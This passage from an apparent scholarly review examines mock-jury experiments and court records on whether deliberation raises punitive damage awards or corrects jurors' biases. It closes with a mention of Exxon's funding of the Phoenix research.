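Other studies that compared awards before and after discussion mostly found increases. Students in Kaplan and Miller's experiment, which found more social pressure in discussions of punitive damages, deliberated about a personal injury case under either a unanimity or a majority rule. According to Robbennolt, juries gave larger punitive awards than individuals when they had to be unanimous, but not significantly larger ones when a majority could decide. Compensatory awards did not rise significantly under either rule. Kaplan and Miller suggested that a jury that needs every vote cannot ignore a member who wants an extreme award.

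Unanimity did not make the Phoenix ratings generally harsher, so any such effect must depend on the dollar scale. On that scale, the most severe juror can be millions above the others, while the most lenient can go no lower than zero. A majority can leave out both jurors, but a unanimous jury must get both to agree on one figure, and a compromise midway between their dollar amounts favors the severe juror.

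Fewer than half of the states required unanimous civil verdicts when Robbennolt wrote, so Kaplan and Miller's result could mean that the shift does not occur in many states. However, the result comes from one experiment with students, and the lack of a significant increase under majority rule does not show that there was no increase. Schkade and colleagues did not vary the verdict rule in Phoenix, and repeating their experiment with majority verdicts would be a simple way to check.

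### Steadier than one juror, less steady than six

The studies also seem to disagree about how deliberation affects the variability of awards. Diamond and colleagues concluded that it has some potential to reduce variability, while Schkade and colleagues concluded that it increases it. Their conclusions differ because Diamond's team compared juries with single jurors, and Schkade's team compared them with statistical juries.

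A small example shows how both conclusions can be right. Suppose nine people judge the same case in three juries of three.

| Jury | Private awards | Median before discussion | Verdict after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000; $300,000; $900,000 | $300,000 | $400,000 |
| 2 | $200,000; $400,000; $2,000,000 | $400,000 | $2,000,000 |
| 3 | $50,000; $500,000; $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $800,000 |

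The standard deviation is 96 percent of the mean for the nine private awards, 64 percent for the three verdicts, and only 20 percent for the three juries' median private awards. A defendant therefore faces proportionally less uncertainty with a jury than with a single juror. But taking the median of three opinions removed most of the variation, and discussion restored much of it, mainly because the second jury adopted its most severe member's figure.

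Diamond and colleagues did not report results for statistical juries, but we can roughly estimate how much those juries would have varied. For the table, we applied the square-root rule for independent opinions to the Illinois experiments, dividing the standard deviation for single jurors by √6, or about 2.45. The table again shows each standard deviation as a percentage of the mean.

| | Single jurors | Average of six silent jurors (estimate) | Deliberating juries |
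|---|---|---|---|
| Antitrust damages | 82% | 34% | 45% |
| Beryllium: economic losses | 84% | 34% | 78% |
| Beryllium: pain and suffering | 179% | 73% | 147% |

In all three rows, awards varied less among deliberating juries than among single jurors, but probably more than they would have if six jurors' opinions had been combined without deliberation, as in Phoenix. These estimates are rough. They use an average instead of a median, and they use trimmed beryllium figures for single jurors. Without trimming, the private awards for economic losses had a standard deviation of 271 percent of the mean, so most of the apparent improvement there came from removing the influence of a few extreme jurors. The researchers also showed different versions of each trial to different juries, and combining opinions within a jury would not remove the differences this caused.

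The antitrust juries kept much more of the benefit of combining opinions than the beryllium juries did. This may be because the rival experts had given them a range, which made it hard for any one member to lead the group to an amount in the millions.

Whether this extra spread is harmful depends partly on why jurors disagree in private. Diamond and colleagues tested 21 characteristics and attitudes of the beryllium jurors, and only their views on how much money other injuries deserved consistently predicted the size of their awards. In *Comments on the Vidmar and Diamond Studies*, Saks (1998) was "greatly comforted" by this because it meant that jurors were reacting to the case and not to their own prejudices. On this view the disagreement is mostly noise, which makes the silent median more attractive because it removes much of the noise that a discussion led by one persuasive member can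 bring back.

### Vidmar's criticisms of the Phoenix materials

Vidmar thought the Phoenix experiment could not support conclusions about real juries. In a real trial, jurors may spend days or weeks listening to witnesses and examining documents, and they usually decide for themselves whether the defendant is liable before considering punishment. The Phoenix jurors learned that another jury had already ordered compensation, and they had only a short summary to base everything else on.

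These differences are good reasons not to assume that real awards rise by the same amount. Vidmar also argued that awards rose in the experiment because one-sided facts would lead to group polarization against the defendant. The only case that Schkade and colleagues published in full, about the child who swallowed allergy medicine, has thirteen sentences, and by Vidmar's count only two give the company's side. He argued that balanced materials might have produced no shift or even lower awards.

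As support, Vidmar cites an experiment by Kaplan and Miller in which mock jurors listened to recorded facts about a criminal defendant. Groups that heard incriminating facts moved toward guilt after discussion, and groups that heard exonerating facts moved away from it. This shows that the balance of the evidence can determine which way a group shifts.

The punishment ratings provide a test of Vidmar's explanation, because the same jurors made them after hearing the same facts. If one-sided facts had caused the shift by making jurors more hostile to the companies, the ratings should have risen too. Across the eight cases for which the draft paper gives both figures, juries' average ratings were only 0.04 points higher than individuals' on a scale from 0 to 8, which is far too small a difference to explain the larger awards.

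The Illinois experiments also count against the explanation that one-sided materials caused the shift. Both trials included a real defense, and the suppliers in the antitrust case had an expert who proposed a much lower figure, yet juries still awarded more than individuals. But these juries were deciding on compensation, so the experiments do not prove that balanced materials would leave the shift in punitive awards unchanged.

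The test does not rule out a narrower version of Vidmar's argument. The Phoenix materials included the company's profits, which gave jurors a ready reason to raise the amount, but no evidence that a large award might be excessive. In a real trial, the defense could present an economist or propose a figure. Such arguments concern money, not blame, so omitting them could raise awards without raising ratings. Vidmar cites a review by Edie Greene and Brian Bornstein, who concluded that juries may award less when the defense makes a counteroffer, at least if an expert presents it.

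Vidmar directed the complaint about missing counter-figures mainly at another experiment in the same book, where the plaintiff's lawyer asked for up to $150 million and the defense offered no figure. In the published Phoenix case, neither side named an amount. This may also have been a problem, because a request from either side gives jurors something like a modulus, and even a plaintiff's request can hold awards down. A quarter of the jurors in the beryllium case heard Boyd's lawyer ask for $250,000 for pain and suffering. None of them privately awarded more than $1 million, whereas 5 percent of the others did. When Diamond and colleagues counted every award above $1 million as $1 million, the average was $149,345 with the request and $225,674 without it.

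Vidmar's other objection was that each Phoenix juror judged the same case repeatedly, alone and in a group, on two scales. A juror who has just defended a severe rating may feel obliged to support a large award, and real juries never face this sequence. But some juries set their dollar award first, and the severity shift should have been much weaker in those juries if the earlier rating had caused it. The order made no significant difference. Unlike real jurors, the participants still wrote down a private figure before deliberating. That could have made some of them more reluctant to change their minds, but it does not explain why the group would move upward.

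Vidmar invited the book's authors to respond to an earlier version of the article and reports a reply from one of them, W. Kip Viscusi. Viscusi corrected Vidmar's account of his own proposals for limiting punitive damages but did not address the deliberation experiment. In the book, the authors had already defended their methods in general terms, arguing that their simplified tasks included the basic responsibilities of real jurors and that their results had held up across several experiments. This consistency is less reassuring if every experiment left out the same feature of a trial, which was Vidmar's main concern.

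### Did the juries have good reasons?

Two other legal scholars reviewed the book and accepted more of its evidence. Catherine Sharkey, whose 2003 review Vidmar summarizes, praised the data collection but thought the authors went too far in recommending that juries no longer set punitive damages. She also thought they paid too little attention to judges' power to reduce extreme awards. Such reductions could remove some of the spread that deliberation adds, particularly among the largest awards. The reductions would do less to offset the general rise in awards, because a judge who sees only the verdict cannot know what the jurors wanted before deliberating.

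Feigenson questioned the authors' standard for calling awards erratic, pointing out that few complicated human judgments are highly predictable. His example was the American law school admission test, whose scores typically have a correlation of 0.41 with first-year grades, about the same as the 0.42 between simulated juries' dollar awards in the Austin study. The comparison is useful, but a law school can also consider an applicant's college grades, whereas a defendant's punishment depends on a single jury.

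Feigenson also noticed that the authors never call the severity shift a flaw, but also offer no explanation that would justify it. Feigenson argues that if jurors raised the award because others gave them convincing new reasons to punish, that is "exactly the kind of reasoned discussion" that deliberation is supposed to produce. Schkade and colleagues had mentioned a similar possibility in their original paper but doubted it.

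If jurors had mainly learned new reasons to condemn the companies, their punishment ratings should have risen along with their awards, so this explanation has the same problem as Vidmar's. It works better if the new reasons were about money, such as how little a small award would affect a profitable company. But the same discussion could also have raised awards because jurors with lower figures kept quiet, as they tended to do in the antitrust experiment. Feigenson suggested analyzing what jurors say as they deliberate, and Diamond and Casper's transcripts show that this is possible. Researchers could record every amount a juror proposes, the reason given and whether anyone answers, then compare the proposals with the figures the jurors had written down privately.

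## Whether deliberation corrects individual jurors' biases

*Punitive Damages* concluded, in a passage that Vidmar quotes, that jurors' legal tasks often seemed to exceed their "individual and social capacities." The word "social" implies that deliberation does not correct the mistakes jurors make individually. The severity shift cannot show this, because nobody knows the correct award.

Calling a judgment biased requires a standard to compare it with. In *Bias in Judgment*, Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996) distinguish three ways people can fail to meet such a standard. They can miss an answer that logic or arithmetic settles, use information they should ignore, or ignore information they should use. Researchers can measure the last two by comparing judgments of different versions of a case, as Landsman and Rakos did with inadmissible evidence. They can then test whether the difference between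 versions is larger or smaller among juries than among individual jurors.

### How majority rule changes a bias

Kerr and colleagues assume that a group's decision depends on its members' opinions before discussion and on how the group combines them. In the simplest version, the majority wins, which is a fair approximation for juries. Devine recounts that Kalven and Zeisel interviewed jurors from 225 real trials and found that the majority on the first ballot got its verdict more than 90 percent of the time.

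Suppose five jurors have to decide whether a defendant is liable, and each independently has a probability *p* of favoring "liable" before they talk. The jury finds the defendant liable if three, four or five of them start on that side, which has probability

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

If *p* is 40 percent, the three terms are 0.230, 0.077 and 0.010, so the jury's probability is about 32 percent. If a fact the jurors should ignore raises *p* to 60 percent, the jury's probability rises to about 68 percent. The 20-point increase in each juror's probability raises the jury's by more than 36 points because it changes which side is likely to have the majority.

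A biasing fact has less effect on the jury when most jurors already agree. The table shows the same calculation for four starting points.

| Each juror's chance of favoring "liable," without and with the biasing fact | Gap among jurors | The jury's chance of finding liability, without and with the fact | Gap among juries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 60% | 20 points | 31.7% and 68.3% | 36.5 points |
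| 45% and 55% | 10 points | 40.7% and 59.3% | 18.6 points |
| 80% and 90% | 10 points | 94.2% and 99.1% | 4.9 points |
| 5% and 15% | 10 points | 0.1% and 2.7% | 2.5 points |

Kerr and colleagues use the contrast between 45/55 and 5/15 to show that juries can enlarge a bias in an evenly balanced case and shrink the same bias in a lopsided one. Two careful researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the bias by choosing different cases.

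Larger juries strengthen whichever effect is present. When the fact moves jurors from 40 to 60 percent, the gap is about 30 points for juries of three and 51 points for juries of eleven. When it moves them from 80 to 90 percent, the gap for juries of eleven is only about 1 point.

A smaller gap does not always mean a better verdict. If the law clearly requires a finding of "not liable," jurors who favor liability 80 or 90 percent of the time are usually wrong, and juries of five are wrong 94 or 99 percent of the time. The biasing fact makes less difference to the juries only because they would nearly always have erred without it. *Propagation of individual bias through group judgment* describes two experiments on probability problems with correct answers. Majority rule combined people's information well on some problems but did not reduce their bias on the hardest ones.

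Groups can also combine opinions in other ways. If every position with at least one supporter is equally likely to win, the 20-point gap among jurors falls to about 7 points in a jury of five. Psychologists have seen groups behave this way only in a few unusual tasks. A more important exception is when one answer is easy to defend once somebody mentions it, as with a simple mathematics problem. A single member who has the solution can persuade everyone else. If one supporter of "not liable" could always do this, a jury of five would find liability only when all five started out favoring it. That would happen 1 percent of the time without the biasing fact and 8 percent with it.

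So the theory does not predict that groups are generally more biased or less biased than individuals, and the experiments do not settle the question either. Kerr and colleagues found fewer than 30 studies that compared the two. The studies covered 15 kinds of bias, but seven of these were tested in only one study each. Groups enlarged the bias somewhat more often than they reduced it. Many of the experiments also had far fewer groups than individuals, so a bias of the same size could be statistically significant among individuals but not among groups.

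### Information jurors are supposed to ignore

Information that jurors are supposed to ignore is the best-studied case. In an experiment by Thompson, Fong and Rosenhan (1981), mock jurors learned of inadmissible evidence that favored either the prosecution or the defense, and then deliberated. Before discussion, 53 percent of those given the pro-prosecution evidence voted to convict, compared with 38 percent of those given the pro-defense evidence. Among juries, the figures were 39 and 21 percent. Discussion made the juries more lenient, as it often does in criminal cases, but the inadmissible evidence still made a difference of 18 points, compared with 15 among individual jurors. The increase from 15 to 18 points could easily be due to chance.

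MacCoun (1990) studied the effect of a defendant's looks on mock juries of four. Individual jurors convicted the unattractive defendant 12 percentage points more often than the attractive one, and juries did so 18 points more often. Majority rule would produce some increase, but the defendant's looks may also have affected the discussion. When a jury was evenly divided at the start, the side favoring acquittal had its usual advantage only if the defendant was attractive. All four evenly divided juries acquitted the attractive defendant, but only three of ten acquitted the unattractive one.

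Kramer, Kerr and Carroll (1990) found a similar pattern with pretrial publicity. Some of their six-person juries had seen emotional news coverage of the crime, and others milder coverage. The table shows the outcomes for juries that started evenly divided or with four members favoring acquittal.

| Starting votes and coverage | Convicted | Acquitted | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 3, emotional coverage | 6 | 4 | 8 |
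| 3 to 3, milder coverage | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| 4 to 2 for acquittal, emotional coverage | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| 4 to 2 for acquittal, milder coverage | 0 | 9 | 2 |

Juries with the same starting votes were less willing to acquit after emotional coverage. The coverage therefore seems to have done more than change jurors' initial opinions. It may have made those who favored conviction more persuasive or more stubborn. Both experiments were small, and neither pattern quite reaches statistical significance.

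The wider literature also suggests that the bias from such information persists through deliberation. In a review of 206 studies of deliberating juries, Devine lists pretrial publicity and inadmissible evidence among the factors that consistently affect decisions. However, many of those studies did not analyze verdicts at the jury level, so they are better evidence that the bias persists than that deliberation increases it.

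All of these jurors had received the same forbidden information. A real jury might have one member who read a news story and five who did not. Groups tend to discuss what most members already know, so the story may never come up, and even if it sways the juror who read it, the other five can outvote that juror. Deliberation should therefore protect better against one juror's prejudice than against a prejudice that all the jurors share.

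### When discussion reduced the bias

The clearest example of deliberation correcting a bias comes from a 1978 experiment by Kaplan and Miller. Mock jurors saw a reenacted trial for attempted manslaughter in which either the defense lawyer or the prosecutor behaved obnoxiously, but the evidence was the same. Before deliberating, jurors thought the defendant guiltier when his own lawyer was obnoxious. After ten minutes of discussion in juries of twelve, the lawyers' behavior no longer had a significant effect on their ratings of guilt.

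Kaplan's explanation is that jurors know they should not punish a defendant for having an irritating lawyer, so they talk mostly about the evidence. Each juror learns new facts from the others, and the first impression of the lawyer counts for less. If that is right, deliberation reduces the bias by giving jurors better information.

Kerr and colleagues offer an explanation that gives deliberation less credit. Kaplan and Miller had made the case against the defendant either strong or weak, so jurors in each version already leaned one way. Majority rule then pushes opinion further in that direction and brings the two groups closer together, as in the 80/90 example. A close case could test the two explanations, because Kaplan's account implies that discussion would still reduce the bias, while majority rule would enlarge it. In MacCoun's experiment on attractiveness, opinion was more evenly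 balanced and the bias grew. This favors the majority-rule explanation, but the two experiments involved different biases, and jurors may find it easier to set aside a lawyer's manners than a defendant's appearance.

Discussion can also help when people have overlooked something useful. Wright and colleagues (1990) asked people to explain someone's behavior and told them whether most others had acted the same way. If most people did the same thing, the situation is a more likely cause than the person's character. Individuals ignored this information, but groups that discussed the question used it correctly. So did individuals who read a transcript of another group's discussion or a list of arguments written by others. The improvement therefore came from seeing a good argument that few people had thought of by themselves, and it did not require a group decision.

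A group benefits from a good argument only if its members recognize it as good. Tindale, Sheffey and Filkins (1990) tested groups of four on the conjunction error, the mistake of thinking it more likely that two things are both true than that one of them is. The right answer follows from probability theory, yet when three of the four members had avoided the error on their own, their group still made it 58 percent of the time. Members evidently found the wrong answer more convincing in discussion than the right one.

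McGuire and colleagues (1987) found something similar when groups of three chose between a safe option and a gamble. People tend to play safe when they think of the outcomes as gains and to gamble when they think of them as losses. When groups met in person and only one member's preference fitted this tendency, that member usually won over the other two (in five of six groups with gains and six of eight with losses). The pattern disappeared when members communicated by computer, perhaps because it was harder to argue a case that way. More discussion can therefore sometimes spread a common mistake instead of correcting it.

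### Hindsight

Jurors deciding whether a company was reckless must by law judge the risk as it appeared before the accident, even though they know the accident happened. In *What Juries Can't Do Well* (1998), Hastie and Viscusi tested how well people can do this, using a case about a railroad whose track a safety board considered dangerous. Some participants decided whether to lift an order that stopped trains from using the track. Others learned that the railroad had legally kept running and that an accident had then damaged a river and the property along it. This second group decided whether the railroad should pay punitive damages.

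Among 277 mock jurors, 33 percent decided against the railroad before the accident and 67 percent after it. Among 95 judges, the figures were 15 and 25 percent, a difference that chance could explain. The two questions differed, which makes the jurors' result more striking, because punishing a company for recklessness should require stronger grounds than keeping a safety order in force. But judges, like jurors, estimated the risk to be nearly twice as high when they knew about the accident.

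All of these people answered alone. If five jurors with these views followed their majority, they would decide against the railroad about 20 percent of the time before the accident and 80 percent after it, so the gap would grow from 34 points to 59. But the only comparison of individuals and groups that Kerr and colleagues list, by Stahlberg and colleagues (1995), found groups slightly less prone to hindsight bias. Perhaps one member only has to point out that nobody knew there would be an accident. One study cannot settle this, particularly since it did not involve a jury deciding whether to punish a company.

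Hastie and Viscusi also compared the jurors' decisions with Judge Learned Hand's formula, under which a company is careless if the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss exceeds the cost of preventing it. Repairing the track would have cost $2.3 million. If the anticipated loss from an accident was $24 million, a risk above 9.6 percent justified the repair. Some jurors instead read that the loss was $240,000, so even a certain accident would have cost less than the repair. Yet 66 percent of those jurors ruled against the railroad, compared with 68 percent of those who read about the larger loss.

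This failure differs from hindsight bias. The jurors had to decide whether the railroad had consciously disregarded a grave danger, and their instructions did not mention Hand's formula. A juror who refused to weigh the danger to other people against the price of repairs departed from an economist's standard but not necessarily from the law's. Discussion might have left that view unchanged because the jurors saw nothing in it to correct.

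### Requests and counter-figures

People's numerical judgments tend to move toward a figure they have just heard, which psychologists call anchoring. In 1999, Hastie, Schkade and Payne tested whether the amount a plaintiff's lawyer requests has this effect. Jury-eligible people watched a 35-minute presentation about a company that had spilled a toxic chemical and already paid $24.5 million in compensation and fines. The researchers varied the amount requested in the lawyer's closing argument, and larger requests produced much larger awards.

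Vidmar criticized this experiment for leaving out a defense figure. Participants also did not deliberate, which is a more basic limitation for the question of group bias. The experiment shows that a request can influence people who decide alone, but it did not test what happens when they have to justify their figures to others.

Combining jurors' figures would not remove the influence of the lawyer's request. Suppose three jurors privately favor $10 million, $20 million and $50 million after a moderate request, and a larger request would have doubled each figure. The median would then double too, from $20 million to $40 million. Kerr and colleagues likewise argue that, on scales with many possible answers, majority rule leaves a bias as it was if the biasing fact moves everyone's opinion without changing the shape of the distribution. To reduce the influence, discussion would have to make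 jurors distrust the request, for instance if someone points out that the lawyer chose the number to help the client.

The defense can try to counter the plaintiff's request by proposing its own figure. Marti and Wissler (2000) varied both sides' suggestions in a case about pain and suffering that participants judged individually. Both suggestions affected the awards. Raising the plaintiff's request increased awards up to a point, but an extreme request reduced them. There is less evidence from groups that deliberated, but it includes the experiment on which Greene and Bornstein based their conclusion that an expert's counteroffer may lower awards.

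A lower award does not show that the jurors have overcome anchoring, however, because they may now have two anchors instead of one. To test whether deliberation reduces anchoring, researchers would have to give some juries a large request and others a small one, keep the defense figure the same, and see whether the gap between the two groups' awards is narrower after deliberation than before it.

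### Following the judge's instructions

In Hastie, Schkade and Payne's 1998 study of decisions about whether to impose punitive damages, jury-eligible people from the Denver area deliberated in 121 juries of six. They watched videotaped summaries of real cases and received full instructions on the difference between negligence, which is ordinary carelessness, and recklessness, which can justify punishment. Trial and appellate judges had concluded that punitive damages were not warranted in any of the four cases, but most of the mock juries decided that they were.

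Part of the reason was that the jurors did not work through all the conditions the law requires. Hastie and Viscusi's version of the instructions lists four, including that the defendant was aware of a grave danger and that ignoring it was a gross departure from ordinary care. A jury angry about one condition can easily forget to check the others, and the six jurors evidently did not remind one another often enough.

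This is the most direct evidence that deliberation can leave a legal error uncorrected, but the choice of cases makes the size of the error hard to estimate. Because the judges decided against punitive damages in every case, a jury that ignored the instructions and never awarded them would have agreed with the judges every time. Cases in which the judges favored punitive damages would show whether juries were misreading the law or were just more willing than judges to punish.

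Jurors also mix up evidence that the law keeps separate. Greene describes experiments in which mock jurors used the severity of an injury to decide whether the defendant was liable, and the defendant's bad conduct to decide how much compensation the plaintiff needed. If most members of a jury make the same mistake, majority rule will usually preserve it. By the same logic, teaching most jurors the correct rule should improve jury decisions more than individual ones, which is why Kerr and colleagues recommend such training.

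### What "uncorrected" can mean for an award

Anyone can check the conjunction error against a correct answer. For inadmissible evidence, there is at least a legal rule about what jurors must ignore. Anchoring is less clear-cut because judges often let lawyers suggest an amount, and a juror may reasonably treat the suggestion as an argument. But the lawyer's number is not evidence of how badly the company behaved, so a large effect is still a reason for concern. In the severity shift, jurors neither use forbidden evidence nor depart from a known correct amount, so it is not a bias in either of these senses.

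The claim that discussion fails to correct individual bias is therefore well supported only in a limited form. Deliberation does not reliably correct a bias when most jurors share it and no juror has an argument that the others will accept. In close cases it may make the bias worse. But deliberation has sometimes removed a bias, and the experiments on hindsight and requests for damages that the *Punitive Damages* researchers ran with individuals cannot show that juries would have done no better.

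## Punitive awards in real trials and the dispute over Exxon's funding

Real juries seldom award punitive damages, and their typical award is much smaller than the awards in the most serious Phoenix cases. The most representative records come from the Civil Justice Survey of State Courts, for which trained coders collected trial outcomes from clerks' offices in about 45 of the 75 most populous American counties. *Judges, Juries, and Punitive Damages* (Eisenberg, Hannaford and colleagues, 2006) combined the surveys for 1992, 1996 and 2001. Plaintiffs won 11,610 of the trials, and the judge or jury awarded punitive damages in 551 of those, just under 5 percent. About 60 percent of the punitive awards were below $100,000, and about 11 percent were $1 million or more. Awards did not rise significantly over the decade.

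Diamond and Salerno report that in 2005, juries nationwide awarded punitive damages in 3 percent of the tort cases (injury and other civil wrongs) that plaintiffs won. The median award was $55,000, and 17 percent of awards were $1 million or more. These figures are two decades old, so they may not describe juries today.

In *Punitive Damages by Juries in Florida*, Vidmar and Rose (2001) studied cases listed in a commercial publication. Vidmar later tabulated 270 Florida awards from 1988 to 2000. The median ratio of punitive damages to compensation was about 0.7 to 1. It was 0.1 to 1 in motor vehicle cases, many of which involved drunk or otherwise impaired drivers, and 2.5 to 1 in professional negligence cases. Diamond and Salerno warn that commercial publications depend on lawyers' reports and tend to include too many large awards. The typical Florida award may therefore have been even smaller.

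The Florida cases most like the Phoenix ones are the 20 about defective products. Their median punitive award was about $667,000, or 0.8 times the compensation. In Phoenix, the median jury award in the allergy medicine case was $4 million, or 20 times the compensation. The Phoenix cases were not a random sample of lawsuits, and they all had the same fairly low compensation. Still, a difference this large is a good reason not to treat the experiment's dollar amounts as forecasts.

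### Predictable on one scale, erratic on another

Scholars have argued since the 1990s about whether real awards are predictable. *The Predictability of Punitive Damages* (Eisenberg, Goerdt and colleagues, 1997) found a strong correlation between punitive and compensatory awards in a year of jury trials from 45 counties, and again in 25 years of awards from California and Cook County, Illinois. Polinsky's reply, *Are Punitive Damages Really Insignificant, Predictable, and Rational?* (1997), argued that the results were also consistent with juries awarding punitive damages at random.

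The later survey data help explain how they could disagree. The table covers the 539 cases with both kinds of damages.

| | Juries | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| Number of punitive awards | 438 | 101 |
| Median ratio of punitive damages to compensation | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Mean ratio | 2.90 | 1.60 |
| Standard deviation of the ratio | 13.81 | 4.54 |
| Variation in log awards that compensation explains | 50% | 81% |

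For juries, the line that best fits the data is

log₁₀(punitive award) = 0.751 + 0.807 × log₁₀(compensation)

If a jury awards $200,000 in compensation, the formula predicts a punitive award of about $107,000. Compensation explains half of the variation in punitive awards, which is a lot for a single fact about a case. But the variation is measured in logarithms, so a tenfold error counts the same whether the award is $10,000 or $10 million.

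If the logarithms of jury awards follow a bell curve, their published distribution gives a rough estimate of what this means in dollars. The 90th percentile is about 500 times the 10th among all jury awards, and still about 80 times the 10th among awards with the same compensation. So when compensation is $200,000, the middle 80 percent of punitive awards would run from about $12,000 to nearly $1 million. The awards are arguably predictable in a statistical sense, but with a range this wide, the prediction may be of little use to a company.

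These results are consistent with the Phoenix experiment. Every Phoenix case had the same compensation, so compensation could not explain why those juries' awards differed. For the same case, the 90th percentile award was about 50 times the 10th percentile award. Some of the 80-fold range in real trials must come from differences in how badly the defendants behaved. Real juries hearing identical evidence would therefore probably vary less than that, but the records cannot show how much less.

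Karpoff and Lott (1999), in *On the Determinants and Importance of Punitive Damage Awards*, were more pessimistic than Eisenberg's team about how predictable punitive awards are. According to Vidmar, they found that the type of lawsuit and the defendant company explained only 1 to 2 percent of the variation in awards. Vidmar objects that these two measures are too crude to support any conclusion about unpredictability, and notes that Karpoff and Lott also found awards to be significantly related to compensation. Neither measure captures how outrageous the defendant's conduct was, which mattered most to the mock jurors in Austin.

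The largest awards are the hardest to predict. In *Punitive Damages: How Judges and Juries Perform*, Joni Hersch and Kip Viscusi identified 63 punitive awards of at least $100 million, 95 percent of them by juries, and found no significant correlation with compensation. However, a sample of only enormous awards leaves out the cases in which modest compensation went with modest punishment, and those cases produce much of the correlation. In *The Relation Between Punitive and Compensatory Awards*, Eisenberg, Hans and Wells (2006) analyzed the giant awards together with ordinary ones. After correcting for the oversampling of large cases, they found that compensation explained 55 percent of the variation in log punitive awards.

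This shows that the giant awards fit a general pattern, but that is little help to a company that already expects to face one. In a separate list of the 100 largest verdicts that included punitive damages between 2001 and 2004, Eisenberg, Hans and Wells found no significant relationship between punitive and compensatory damages in three of the four years.

### Why the records cannot show a severity shift

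None of these studies can show whether deliberation raised the awards, because no court asked the jurors for their figures before they deliberated. A median award of $55,000 is consistent with jurors having privately favored either $20,000 or $100,000.

A strong correlation between punitive and compensatory awards does not rule out a severity shift either. If deliberation tripled every punitive award, it would add the same constant to each one on a logarithmic scale, and the correlation would not change.

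Judges decide alone, so if deliberation makes juries more severe, we might expect juries to award higher punitive damages than judges do. The median ratios of punitive to compensatory damages are almost the same for both. Deliberation could still make juries more severe, because judges might favor larger punishments than jurors do before any discussion. Deliberation may also raise compensation, as it did in the Illinois experiments, and if it doubled both kinds of damages, the ratio would not change.

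Judges and juries also hear different cases, because the parties can often choose between them. In the 1996 and 2001 surveys, juries awarded punitive damages to 2.2 percent of winning plaintiffs with bodily injuries, and judges to 6.1 percent. In cases without bodily injury, the rates were 11.6 percent for juries and 3.5 percent for judges. Juries might have been more lenient toward companies that injured people, or judges might have heard the worst injury cases. Eisenberg and colleagues caution that they cannot settle this with their data.

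The records are also limited because most lawsuits never produce a verdict. Eisenberg's team estimates that fewer than 1 percent of filed civil cases end in a punitive award. A company that fears an enormous award may settle before trial, so the cases that remain could be unusually mild, or they could be the ones in which the company misjudged the danger. Polinsky argues that punitive damages may greatly affect litigation even though few trials end with them. There is little evidence on settlements, but a study of six Georgia counties, which the Supreme Court cited in 2008, found that asking for punitive damages had no significant effect on whether a case settled.

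Occasionally, two juries hear nearly the same case. *Punitive Damages* describes two identical lawsuits against BMW in Alabama, tried before the same judge. One jury awarded $4 million in punitive damages, and the other awarded none. The difference shows how unpredictable awards can be, but it isn't evidence of a severity shift, because the jurors who chose $4 million might have wanted that much before deliberating.

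### What the Arizona recordings add

The 50 trials that the Arizona Jury Project videotaped are the best evidence of how real civil jurors talk. Diamond and Salerno report that 79 percent of the jurors' comments about legal issues were consistent with the law, and that other jurors explicitly corrected 47 percent of the errors. These jurors did better than comprehension tests would suggest, although some uncorrected errors seem to have affected awards.

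The researchers also found that many jurors had only tentative views when deliberations began. If real jurors, unlike those in Phoenix, often have no figure in mind until somebody proposes one, their award may have no clear starting point to shift from. The first amount mentioned might then matter more than it did in the experiment.

When jurors do discuss money, they consider things the judge has not told them to. Plaintiffs usually have to pay their own lawyers, and courts usually keep information about insurance from the jury. Both topics can seem relevant to jurors, because a plaintiff who has to give part of the award to a lawyer will not be fully compensated, and one whose insurer has paid the medical bills may need less. The first is a reason for a larger award and the second for a smaller one, so discussing such topics does not necessarily favor the plaintiff.

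The recordings are much less informative about punishment. Juries award punitive damages in fewer than 2 percent of tort verdicts, so 50 ordinary trials would probably include one such award at most. Researchers studying the severity shift this way would need permission to record many more trials in which punitive damages were at issue, and would have to ask each juror for a private figure before deliberation.

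### Reductions after the verdict

Defendants often pay less than the jury awards. The trial judge can reduce the award, an appeals court can reduce it further, and the parties can agree on a smaller sum to avoid an appeal. Of the twenty largest Florida awards, at least half ended in a reduced payment or none. In six of them, the defendant had no lawyer at trial. Vidmar also quotes an earlier finding by Viscusi that plaintiffs in product cases received only 29 percent of the punitive damages juries had awarded them.

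Since 1996, the U.S. Supreme Court has also applied constitutional limits to punitive awards. *BMW v. Gore* arose from the $4 million Alabama verdict, in which the buyer of a repainted car also received $4,000 in compensation. Alabama's highest court halved the punitive award, but the U.S. Supreme Court held that $2 million was still grossly excessive. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Court rejected a punitive award of $145 million on top of $1 million in compensation and wrote that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Del Rossi and Viscusi's *The Changing Landscape of Blockbuster Punitive Damages Awards* (2009) found that the *State Farm* decision reduced both the number and the size of awards of $100 million or more.

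A limit on the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would correct the severity shift unevenly. Suppose a court had capped the Phoenix awards at nine times the $200,000 compensation, or $1.8 million. In the molten sulphur case, the cap would have cut the median jury award from $10 million to $1.8 million, close to the $1.5 million that individuals favored. But it would not have changed the median award in the motorcycle case, where juries awarded $1.5 million and individuals only $500,000. The cap would also reduce extreme awards that deliberation did not produce.

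A more recent case shows that punitive awards can differ greatly in amount while remaining a similar multiple of compensation. In 2021, a federal jury in San Francisco awarded Owen Diaz, a Black former worker at Tesla's factory, $6.9 million in compensation for racial harassment and $130 million in punitive damages. The judge reduced these to $1.5 million and $13.5 million. Diaz rejected the reduction and chose a new trial on damages, and in 2023 a second jury awarded $175,000 and $3 million. The first jury's punitive award was 43 times the second's, but the two awards were about 19 and 17 times the compensation. The two juries did not see identical trials.

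McMichael (2022) proposes a firmer rule that would limit punitive damages except in cases of death or injury. In those cases, courts would set total damages using the value of a statistical life, a figure economists derive from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. The rule would make awards easier to predict, but judges would have to accept deterrence as the main purpose of the award, which many jurors do not.

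### Exxon's support and footnote 17

In 1989, the supertanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground off Alaska and spilled millions of gallons of oil. In 1994, a jury ordered Exxon to pay $5 billion in punitive damages. Justice Stephen Breyer later wrote that the jury could reasonably have believed Exxon knowingly left a relapsed alcoholic in command of the ship. While appealing the award, Exxon funded research on how juries set punitive damages, including the Phoenix experiment and much of the other work in *Punitive Damages*.

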